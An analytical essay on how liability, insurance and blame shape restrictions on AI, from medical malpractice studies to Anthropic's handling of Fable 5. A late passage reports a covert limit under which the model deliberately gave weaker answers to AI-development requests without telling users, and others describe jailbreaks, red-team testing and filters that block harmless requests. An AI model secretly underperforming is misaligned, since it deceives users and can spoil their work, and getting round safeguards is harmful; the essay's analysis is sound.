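Lawyers expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from using AI well. In 2019 Price, Gerke and Cohen analyzed eight situations in which a doctor receives advice from an AI system. They concluded, as Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that doctors would be liable only if they departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. The legally safest use of AI was therefore as a "confirmatory tool", and a doctor would have a legal reason to ignore an AI that correctly recommended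 an unusual dose.

Experiments with mock jurors point to a different conclusion. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

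| AI's advice | US rating if the doctor accepted | US rating if the doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard care | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Accepting standard advice looked better than rejecting it, while accepting nonstandard advice looked no worse than rejecting it. The 248 German doctors in the study showed the same pattern. If real courts judge similarly, doctors have less to fear from following nonstandard AI advice than Price and colleagues thought. But the experiment collected ratings rather than verdicts, and it used a single cancer case. It also assumed that the hospital had already adopted the AI, so it can't show whether a ban would have been legally safer.

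A study of more than 1,300 mock jurors comes closer to answering that, because it included a case without AI. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when the AI also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI caught it.

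These percentages don't support the conclusion that a hospital is legally safer without an AI system that can contradict its radiologists. Suppose radiologists working alone would miss 100 brain bleeds, and every patient sues. Without AI, the hospital would lose about 56 cases. With an AI system that flags 80 of the 100, it would lose about 70 if the radiologists ignored every flag, but only 40 if they acted on half of them. Once they act on about one flag in four, the hospital loses fewer cases than it would without AI, and more patients get the right treatment.

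The AI system will also raise false alarms, and lawsuits could make these more expensive. Some of the same researchers tested how mock jurors assign blame in another experiment, with 282 participants. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who read a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% blamed one who had also read it before seeing the flag. Both radiologists missed the bleeding. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings of every scan, whether or not the second reading finds anything. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, also warns that radiologists who are afraid to disagree with AI will order follow-up tests that worry patients and raise costs.

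### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

People who sue chatbot makers mostly allege that the chatbots had too few restrictions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death, and *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a similar case. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

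Other cases concern medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment until a massive blood clot reached the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court had tested the parents' allegation when EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reported the suit.

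A chatbot that refused every medical question would avoid claims like these, and the people it could have helped would have no one to sue. Yet in January 2026 OpenAI moved further into health advice by launching a health service within ChatGPT that can connect to users' medical records. If liability were driving developers toward the strictest control, they would be withdrawing from health advice.

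Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, is the clearest case of a company adopting a strict restriction after a lawsuit. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. Regulators and legislators were also pressuring it by then, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

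Character.AI's restriction addresses part of the threat, since the suits alleged that long, emotional conversations had harmed teenagers. It also blocks many harmless conversations, and it works only if the company can tell who is under 18. In September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, that company introduced milder controls, which let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT. Without figures on harm under each policy, it is impossible to tell whether Character.AI was too strict or OpenAI too lenient.

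The suits may also leave the standard of care vague for years. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including the mother's, and other developers can learn little from a settlement about what a court would have considered reasonable.

### When developers escape liability

The opposite worry is that developers take too little care because other people pay for the harm. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors and hospitals bear the liability for medical AI under current law. Suppliers can also use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Such a contract gives a hospital good reason to restrict a tool, but gives the company that could make the tool safer less reason to do so.

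Liability also falls short when harms are very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the firm in the example could pay at most 20 of the 100 in harm, it would spend nothing on care even if courts blamed it for every accident, because its expected damages without care would be only 8, less than the cheapest precaution. A developer whose model helped someone cause a pandemic couldn't pay for all the harm either, so lawsuits give developers little reason to adopt strict filters on biology, even if those filters are justified.

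Liability is more likely to make developers too cautious about harms that can be traced to them and that they can afford to pay for, such as a death after a recorded conversation. At the same time, it is likely to leave the same developers too careless about harms that are enormous or hard to trace.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Liability insurance usually makes a lawsuit less threatening, but some insurers have begun to withdraw it for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

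Insurers have a reason for this even if AI isn't especially dangerous. They can absorb one large claim more easily than 10,000 claims that arrive together because every customer used the same faulty model.

An insurance exclusion for AI could push a small company to ban its use. Suppose AI would earn the company 50 a year but carry a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing 2,000. The expected loss is 20, so a company with fairly priced insurance would use AI. Without insurance, the lawsuit could bankrupt the company, and a cautious owner might reasonably give up the 50.

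A broad exclusion also gives companies little incentive to choose controls that fit the threat. If a policy excludes every claim that involves AI, a company is no better covered when it uses a carefully filtered tool than when it uses a free chatbot. An insurer that charged less for good controls would reward the company for using the filter. Banning AI doesn't guarantee coverage either, because if staff use it secretly, a resulting claim could fall under the same exclusion. Some insurers do cover AI. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It is unknown how many employers have banned AI because of an exclusion, and the exclusions are too recent to explain the bans of 2023.

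### Damage caps and safe harbors

Lawmakers can change these incentives by limiting damages or by creating a safe harbor, a rule that protects an organization from liability if it meets a stated standard. How well either reform works depends on which mistake the courts are causing firms to make. The table shows how much the firm in the example would spend on care under each reform, where 10 is the right amount.

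| Reform | Spending with the demanding court | Spending with the haphazard court |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Damages halved | 10 | 0 |
| Damages doubled | 20 | 10 |
| Safe harbor for spending 10 or more | 10 | 10 |
| Safe harbor for spending 20 or more | 20 | 0 |

Halving damages corrects excessive care but not insufficient care. Calfee and Craswell likewise find that the best adjustment to damages can be an increase or a reduction. The medical evidence suggests that caps reduce unnecessary care, although other studies are less consistent, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*. Caps also leave badly injured patients with less compensation. A cap would worsen the problem of too little care among AI developers that already escape most liability.

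A safe harbor set at the right level works with both courts, which makes it the more attractive reform, but lawmakers have to know what that level is. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A company there can defend itself against some lawsuits by showing that its security program followed a recognized framework, such as one from NIST. A similar rule for AI could protect a hospital that approved one tool and blocked patient data from entering it, which would remove a legal reason for a total ban. If the rule required only a written policy, it would reward symbolic compliance.

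A standard can also become outdated. The standard of care already works as a safe harbor for doctors, and Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* that it may discourage them from relying on correct AI advice that departs from the standard. A safe harbor for AI would need regular revision, or it would continue to protect those who use outdated controls after better ones became available.

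The effect of liability protection also depends on who receives it. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish how their models work and where they fail. Doctors would know more about the tools but carry more of the liability, so hospitals might restrict AI more and developers might take less care.

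Courts could reduce some of the distortion without new limits on liability. In the Brown University study, half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding. That fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Jurors who know that a tool makes mistakes seem less inclined to treat every missed diagnosis as negligence, which would make a demanding court slightly more lenient. Hospitals and developers would first have to measure their tools' error rates, and a hospital that bans AI has none of its own to measure.

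## Defensive decisions by the people who approve AI

Courts and insurers put pressure on an organization, but an individual usually decides whether to approve an AI tool, and their interests can differ from the organization's. A manager makes a defensive decision when they believe their hospital should adopt a tool but refuse it because a leak could end their career. By contrast, a hospital that refuses a tool because it expects to lose lawsuits is protecting its own money.

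### What makes a decision defensive

*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), short for "cover your ass", defines a defensive decision as one in which a manager thinks one option is best for the organization but deliberately chooses a second-best option to protect themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a manager who has already decided what to do hires a consulting firm anyway, so that the firm can take the blame if the plan fails.

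The definition depends on what the manager believes. An approver who sincerely overestimates the danger of leaks is mistaken, not defensive.

Defensive decisions also differ from risk aversion. The manager of a small clinic that a single lawsuit could bankrupt might serve the clinic by refusing a tool that is beneficial on average. A defensive decision can even increase the organization's risk. Before the financial crisis of 2008, some investors thought assets were overvalued but bought them anyway because everyone else was buying.

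One way to separate these motives is to ask what the approver would recommend if nobody could trace the decision to them. An approver worried about the clinic's finances or legal position would still refuse the tool, while a defensive approver would accept it.

### How often managers decide defensively

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past 12 months had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5; 80% of managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half were defensive.

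Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team responded to failure by looking for its causes instead of for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). Those who spoke up to their superiors also reported fewer, though the link was weaker (−0.15). Together with job satisfaction, age and several other factors, these two explained only about 13% of the variation in how many defensive decisions managers reported.

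The managers were reporting on themselves, and the researchers think the managers probably understated the problem. The invitation was also passed down the hierarchy, so superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. But the sample could be biased the other way too, because managers frustrated with a culture of blame had more reason to fill in the questionnaire. The correlations don't show that blame causes defensive decisions, because a manager who has made a poor decision may describe the team as unforgiving to excuse it.

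The managers' examples covered more than fear of blame. Of 298 relevant examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict with peers or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague in the team to avoid a confrontation, and part of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another kept a bad IT supplier because nobody had made the effort to find a better one, which looks more like inertia than self-protection. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important cause, so defensive medicine is an imperfect model for managers' decisions.

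The average of 2.5 therefore overestimates how often these managers gave up a good option for fear of blame. But conflict avoidance could also lead to a ban on AI. If the head of security objects loudly to a tool and the staff who want it say little, refusing it is the easier choice.

None of the questions put to the managers were about AI, and a single public administration can't represent all employers. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies, but gives no figures.

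Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, developed a ten-item scale to measure how defensively people make decisions and used it in a study of 187 people in the United Kingdom. They first asked about job insecurity and psychological safety, the shared belief that team members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake, without being punished. Six weeks later they asked the same people how they made decisions. Those who had felt safe were less inclined to avoid risky decisions (a correlation of −0.20) and more willing to make them (0.30). Those who had feared losing their jobs showed the opposite pattern (0.20 and −0.18).

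The six-week gap makes it less likely that a bad mood on one day affected both sets of answers, but the study can't establish causation. The scale also fits the definition poorly. Someone who agrees with the statement "I like to leave risky decisions to others" may simply be cautious, because the statement doesn't mention whether another option would have been better for the organization.

### Why an approver refuses a good tool

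Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI tool is worth 100 to an organization but carries a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000. Its expected value to the organization is 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80, so the organization should adopt it. The person who approves it gets 1 in credit, but 100 in blame if the loss happens, for an expected value of 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1. Refusing brings neither credit nor blame, so the approver refuses.

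This approver refuses because the ratio of credit to blame is too low, not because of an aversion to risk. Someone who cared only about the average result would refuse as well. The organization gains from the tool as long as the chance of a loss is below 100/1,000, or 10%, but the approver gains only if it is below 1/100, or 1%. The approver will therefore refuse every tool with a risk between 1% and 10%, although the organization would benefit from all of them. If the credit rose to 10, or the blame fell to 10, the approver would accept exactly the tools that the organization wants.

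The same reasoning can explain why an approver would choose a ban over a control that fits the threat better. In the earlier hospital example, the approved tool led to 10 leaks a week, while a ban that some staff ignored led to 30. Suppose the approver gets 1 unit of blame for each leak through the approved tool, but only 0.1 for each leak through a forbidden chatbot, because an employee broke the rules. The approver would then expect 10 units of blame a week from the approved tool and 3 from the ban. A defensive approver chooses the ban, even though it leads to three times as many leaks.

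### Blame for acts and omissions

In the example, the approver gets no blame for refusing. Refusing a tool can also do harm, but people tend to judge someone more harshly for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 results from 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some tests suggested that journals had favored positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) successfully repeated a 1991 experiment on the bias with 313 new participants.

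One explanation is that an act seems to cause harm more directly than a failure to act does. The harm from refusing a tool is much harder to trace than an approved tool's mistake, which an investigator can link to the person who signed for it.

The meta-analysis found stronger effects on blame than on people's own decisions. This is consistent with approvers who do not strongly prefer inaction themselves but expect others to judge them as if inaction were preferable.

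Omission bias explains slow approvals and refusals of new tools better than it explains bans on popular ones. An approver who leaves a request unanswered has only failed to act, but one who bans a chatbot that staff already use has taken something away from them, and they know whom to blame.

### Judging approvers by process or by outcome

How much an approver fears blame also depends on whether superiors judge the results of a decision (outcome accountability) or how the approver reached it (process accountability). *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to answer for a decision reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

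The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people know, before they decide, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they said or did before. People who know what their audience thinks can just agree with it. For example, an approver who reports to a security chief known to dislike AI can refuse a tool without thinking much about it. *Do the Right Thing* tested accountability on the staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

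Outcome accountability is hard on approvers because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. If someone approves 50 tools like the one in the example, and the tools' risks are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one large loss, even though the organization can expect to gain 4,000 overall. If superiors remember only the loss, they will punish an approver who made good decisions.

Process accountability would protect this approver. After a leak, superiors would ask whether the approver had written down a threat model, compared several controls and estimated the risk realistically. But *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on US intelligence agencies, warns that such a system can become a bureaucratic ritual for deflecting awkward questions, much like symbolic compliance. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on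 judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) disputes the view that judging people by process is always better than judging them by outcome.

Accountability for both process and outcome may work best. In a forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who were accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone. It would be harder to judge AI approvers this way. Tournament organizers can score all of a forecaster's many predictions, but an approver makes few decisions and seldom learns what a refused tool would have done. A score based on outcomes would therefore count leaks from approved tools but miss the benefits of refused ones.

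A more basic limit, according to Tetlock and Mellers, is that accountability can only change which errors people make unless it gives them better information or leads them to use it better. An organization that punishes approvers for every missed harm will miss fewer harms but get more false positives, and its approvers will be no better at telling safe tools from dangerous ones.

### Whether AI offers less cover than a human adviser

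Approvers may also worry that people will judge a decision more harshly if it relied on AI. Experiments on this give mixed results, partly because they measure blame for different people.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Another 633 participants in the United States could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice. These participants knew whether the person had received advice, what it recommended, and whether it came from a human or an AI.

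| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Human advised the selfish choice | 4.35 |
| AI advised the selfish choice | 4.33 |
| Human advised the generous choice | 6.21 |
| AI advised the generous choice | 6.03 |

Following advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring it increased the punishment. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made no significant difference. Participants considered people more responsible for a selfish choice when they had followed an AI's advice, but didn't punish them more. However, the experiment tested selfish behavior, and people may react differently to an honest mistake.

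Two other studies suggest that some blame can shift to an AI. In *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, people blamed themselves less after following a wrong suggestion from a computer than after following one from a person. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robots that gave moral advice more than they blamed humans who gave the same advice.

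Managers may not trust an AI to protect them in this way. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch gave 143 managers a deliberately bad sales forecast from either a human expert or an AI. The managers could earn more by correcting it. They would have to write a justification if their final forecast was wrong by more than 10%, but some were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

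With a human adviser, the exemption cut the average correction from 5.05% to 2.76%. These managers accepted a worse forecast to protect themselves. With an AI adviser, the correction didn't shrink, at 5.18% without the exemption and 5.99% with it. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers prefer human scapegoats because they expect superiors to accept them more readily. Managers who found the AI easy to interact with were more willing to use it as a scapegoat.

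This evidence is weak. Only 23 managers with a human adviser and 33 with an AI received the exemption, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The explanation also doesn't fit the design well, because the researchers promised both groups the same exemption, so nobody needed to persuade a superior. Writing 200 characters is also a much milder penalty than losing a job.

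All four experiments concern advice on a single decision. They don't test how much blame falls on the person who let an organization use the AI, which is what an approver has to worry about. That person can also seek protection in other ways, such as hiring a consultant or asking a committee to share the decision.

### When the defensive choice is to adopt AI

If fear of blame can lead approvers to restrict AI, it should also lead them to adopt it when refusing becomes more dangerous for them. Suppose the board wants AI, and an approver who refuses a tool loses 5 in standing. Competitors already use the tool, so a loss from using it brings 20 in blame instead of 100. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same reasoning among mutual fund managers who follow the crowd because they believe "they can't fire all of us".

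The credit for approving is still 1. The approver accepts a tool if the expected result of approving, 1 − (risk × blame), is better than the result of refusing.

| Approver's situation | Cost of refusing | Blame for a loss | Highest risk the approver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody demands AI | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| The board demands AI | 5 | 100 | 6% |
| The board demands AI and competitors use it | 5 | 20 | 30% |

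The organization benefits from tools with a risk of up to 10%. Pressure from the board alone improves the approver's decisions because it offsets some of their excessive caution. Adding the protection of the crowd makes the approver too lax. The organization would lose 100 on average from a tool with a 20% risk, but the approver would still approve it, because they would lose 3 by approving and 5 by refusing.

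The investors who joined the crowd before 2008 show that defensive decisions can also lead people to say yes. The evidence that this happens with AI is circumstantial. In ISACA's polls, far more organizations permitted generative AI by 2025 than had a formal policy on it. Defensive adoption would produce this gap, because an approver under pressure needs to say yes quickly and gains little from careful controls. But ordinary demand from employees would produce it too. The US War Department's campaign against barriers to AI may also have changed the incentives, since an official there can now expect criticism for delaying a tool to test it further.

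If this account is right, approvers will be strictest where one identifiable person signs for the tool, a loss would be easy to trace, the benefits are spread over many people, and few similar organizations have adopted AI. They will also relax as their peers adopt it, even if the tools are no safer. An organization responding to the threat would instead wait for better safeguards or for evidence that the danger was smaller than feared. Researchers could test this by checking whether approvals tend to follow adoption by competitors or improvements in the tools.

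### What has reduced defensive choices

The best evidence on causes comes from *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organization responded to workplace scenarios. Managers made more defensive choices when psychological safety was low and the leader lacked authenticity, meaning honesty, fairness and consistency. Around 18% of participants made the most defensive choices under these conditions, and an authentic leader reduced that to 12%, according to a student summary, *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025). Neither psychological safety nor authentic leadership made a significant difference by itself, and an authentic leader brought no further improvement where people already felt safe.

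A fall of six percentage points is worthwhile but modest, and people may behave differently when their own careers are at stake.

The experiment also produced an estimate, based on the managers' own guesses, that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities. Tran and colleagues report that managers called 20% of their own most important decisions defensive, but 34% of their colleagues'. The managers valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best one. Losing 30% of the value of 34% of decisions comes to about 10%, close to the published estimate. Using the 20% that managers gave for their own decisions, the loss would be about 6%.

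Marx-Fleck and colleagues recommend that senior managers reward good process instead of good outcomes. They also cite a review of team-building programs, which found no single reliable way to make people feel safe at work.

An organization could also change the approver's incentives directly, though none of these studies tested this on AI. It could require written reasons for refusing a tool as well as for approving one. At present, the extra work of justifying a decision may fall only on those who approve, as it does on US officials who grant waivers.

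Sharing the decision is another option, but its effect depends on the pressure from above. In the example, a committee that cut each member's blame from 100 to 20 would raise the highest risk members accept from 1% to 5%, closer to the organization's own limit of 10%. If the board were also demanding AI, the same committee would approve tools with a risk of up to 30%.

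## When the strictest control is justified

An approver who worries only about harm, not blame, can still have a good reason to choose the strictest control. Some harms are catastrophic or irreversible, their probability may be unknown, and a more targeted control may not exist yet. Starting strict may be wise in these cases because an organization can loosen a control later but can't undo a catastrophe.

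This precautionary argument holds only when its premises are true, and they are true of some restrictions and false of others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because the company released it in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked and has published its reasons for most of the changes it made afterwards.

### How likely harm must be to justify blocking

Suppose a model receives a request that has a chance p of being harmful. Answering brings a benefit B if the request is harmless and a loss L if it is harmful, while blocking brings neither. The expected value of answering is

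(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is negative when p, the chance of harm, is greater than B/(B + L), so the developer should block the request whenever that is the case.

The threshold is about one in a million if the loss is a million times the benefit, and about one in a thousand if the loss is a thousand times as large. The table shows the expected value of answering, with B set to 1.

| Chance that the request is harmful | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 1,000,000 |
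|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −9 | −9,999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | −99 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the chance of harm is one in 10,000, the developer should let the model answer when the loss would be 1,000 and block the answer when the loss would be 1,000,000. A single level of strictness would get one of these cases wrong. A filter that is right for questions about dangerous viruses will therefore be much too strict for questions about spam.

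The rule also gives the earlier result for the hospital, where the ban that everybody obeyed was worth choosing only if a leak was as bad as losing about 86 harmless tasks. At that loss, B/(B + L) is about 1.2%, which is also the share of leaks among the extra tasks the ban stopped.

When p is unknown, the developer has to average the plausible values, and the pessimistic ones can dominate the result. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that only one in 100 million requests of some kind is harmful, but sees a 10% chance that the figure is one in 100,000. The average is just over one in a million. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the developer should block these requests, even though it believes the danger is probably negligible.

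If taken too far, this reasoning would justify blocking almost anything, because anyone can imagine a loss large enough to make the threshold tiny. To limit it, analysts should use a threat model that describes a plausible route to the harm and what the AI would add. L should include only the added harm. If a search engine or a weaker AI would give the same help, L is close to zero, and the developer should let the AI answer even a rather suspicious request.

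Similarly, B should include only what the user loses when the developer blocks the request. If a weaker model answers instead and provides 90% of the benefit, the user loses only a tenth of it, and the threshold for blocking falls about tenfold. A developer that offers a good substitute can therefore justify a stricter filter than one that refuses.

### Why a temporary block can beat both extremes

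The remaining premises concern time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that opening a model to biology questions would bring a benefit of 100 a month for a year. There is also a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case open access would cause a loss of 50,000. Two months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

| Policy | Expected value over the year |
|---|---|
| Open at once | 1,200 − 500 = 700 |
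| Block all year | 0 |
| Block for two months, test, then open if safe | 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 |
| Block for two months without testing, then open | 1,000 − 500 = 500 |

The temporary block with testing is the best policy, even though opening at once would be better than blocking all year. The temporary block's advantage comes entirely from what the developer learns by testing. A developer that blocks for two months and tests nothing loses two months of benefits and then runs the same risk.

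The developer also has to loosen the block when the tests come out well. If there is more than about a 29% chance that the temporary block will last all year regardless of the results, opening at once is the better policy.

Most workplace bans on AI don't meet these conditions. A leak of patient records does serious but limited harm, and a hospital can often buy a tool that keeps the records from outside companies. Employers who ban AI without testing any alternative also learn nothing, like the developer that waits.

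### A narrow precaution in 2025

A precaution can be narrower than a blanket restriction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in its safety policy. The policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

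According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did not know whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic also wanted to practice using the protections before it needed them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out the risk (TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

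The filters were narrow, and at first covered only biological weapons. Experts had advised Anthropic that AI would add to the danger mainly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. The company therefore focused on stopping universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests, and did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. This fits the blocking rule, because a commonly available fact adds almost no harm, while weeks of expert help might add a lot.

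Anthropic also created exemptions for vetted organizations, explicitly as an alternative to blanket restrictions. It considered whether each organization was legitimate, how good its security was, and whether it had followed Anthropic's rules in the past. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In 2025 the company was unsure about the danger but thought it had a fine enough control. A year later it was no longer confident in the control.

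### Why Fable 5 launched with biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. That day it also gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic gave two reasons for doubting that a narrow biology filter was still enough. It was now concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained its own models for the task.

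The company therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified users each time. Other filters did the same for cybersecurity requests and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of these filters, though this average includes many people who never ask about biology.

The cybersecurity filter also had an unusually wide safety margin, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The filter is meant to stop both clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could serve either attack or defense. If its boundary lay at the edge of the ambiguous requests, every small mistake would let one through. Extending the boundary to include some harmless requests catches more of the dangerous requests that look innocent.

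The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the filter. Many jailbreaks unlock only slightly more than the filter normally allows, and if the margin is wide, that extra content is probably harmless.

A wide safety margin is easier to defend in biology than in cybersecurity. A pandemic could plausibly cause a loss millions of times greater than the benefit of one answer, so blocking a request that has only a tiny chance of causing harm can be worthwhile. Some cyberattacks could also be catastrophic, but many are not, and programmers ask harmless questions about security flaws all the time. The threshold for blocking an ordinary coding question should therefore be higher.

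Anthropic can also be criticized for its timing. It lacked a finer biology filter in June partly because it chose to launch then, and it had commercial reasons not to wait. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public. But waiting would not have helped biologists, who would have had to use older models either way. Compared with holding the model back, launching it with biology blocked made most other users better off and added little biological risk, if the filter worked.

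Tests before the launch gave some support for that condition, at least for cybersecurity. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

### Limits that users could not see

One of Fable's restrictions took effect without users being told. When someone asked for help building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, the model would answer less well than it could. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

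Protests began within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models and was appalled at losing access in secret. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for the same kind of research. Within two days the company apologized and said it would send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it did with biology requests.

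*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing a hidden safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A developer can target a hidden one more narrowly and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson therefore warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the visible version.

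But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one, because the user may build on a deliberately weak answer instead of turning to another tool, as they could after a refusal. The user could then lose more than the B in the blocking rule. A low number of false positives doesn't make up for that if each one can spoil weeks of research.

A wish to look responsible is a poor explanation for these limits, because customers could not see them working. Precaution is a better explanation, but so is competition, because the limits would also have slowed Anthropic's rivals.

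### Suspension and a stricter return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The biology block had also resulted from the lack of a finer control, though a different one.

The jailbreak that prompted the order came from outside researchers. Anthropic first replied that other models could do the same work, including weaker ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and its later tests supported this. If that is right, Fable added almost no harm, and there is no reason to withhold it under the blocking rule.

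Officials could reply that a gap in a safeguard is evidence of other, more serious gaps. That would justify more testing, and perhaps a brief pause if the possible loss were large enough. But it would be hard to sustain as a general policy. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

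On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls. Fable returned on July 1. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was therefore the first to return, and it went to organizations whose identities Anthropic already knew.

Fable returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

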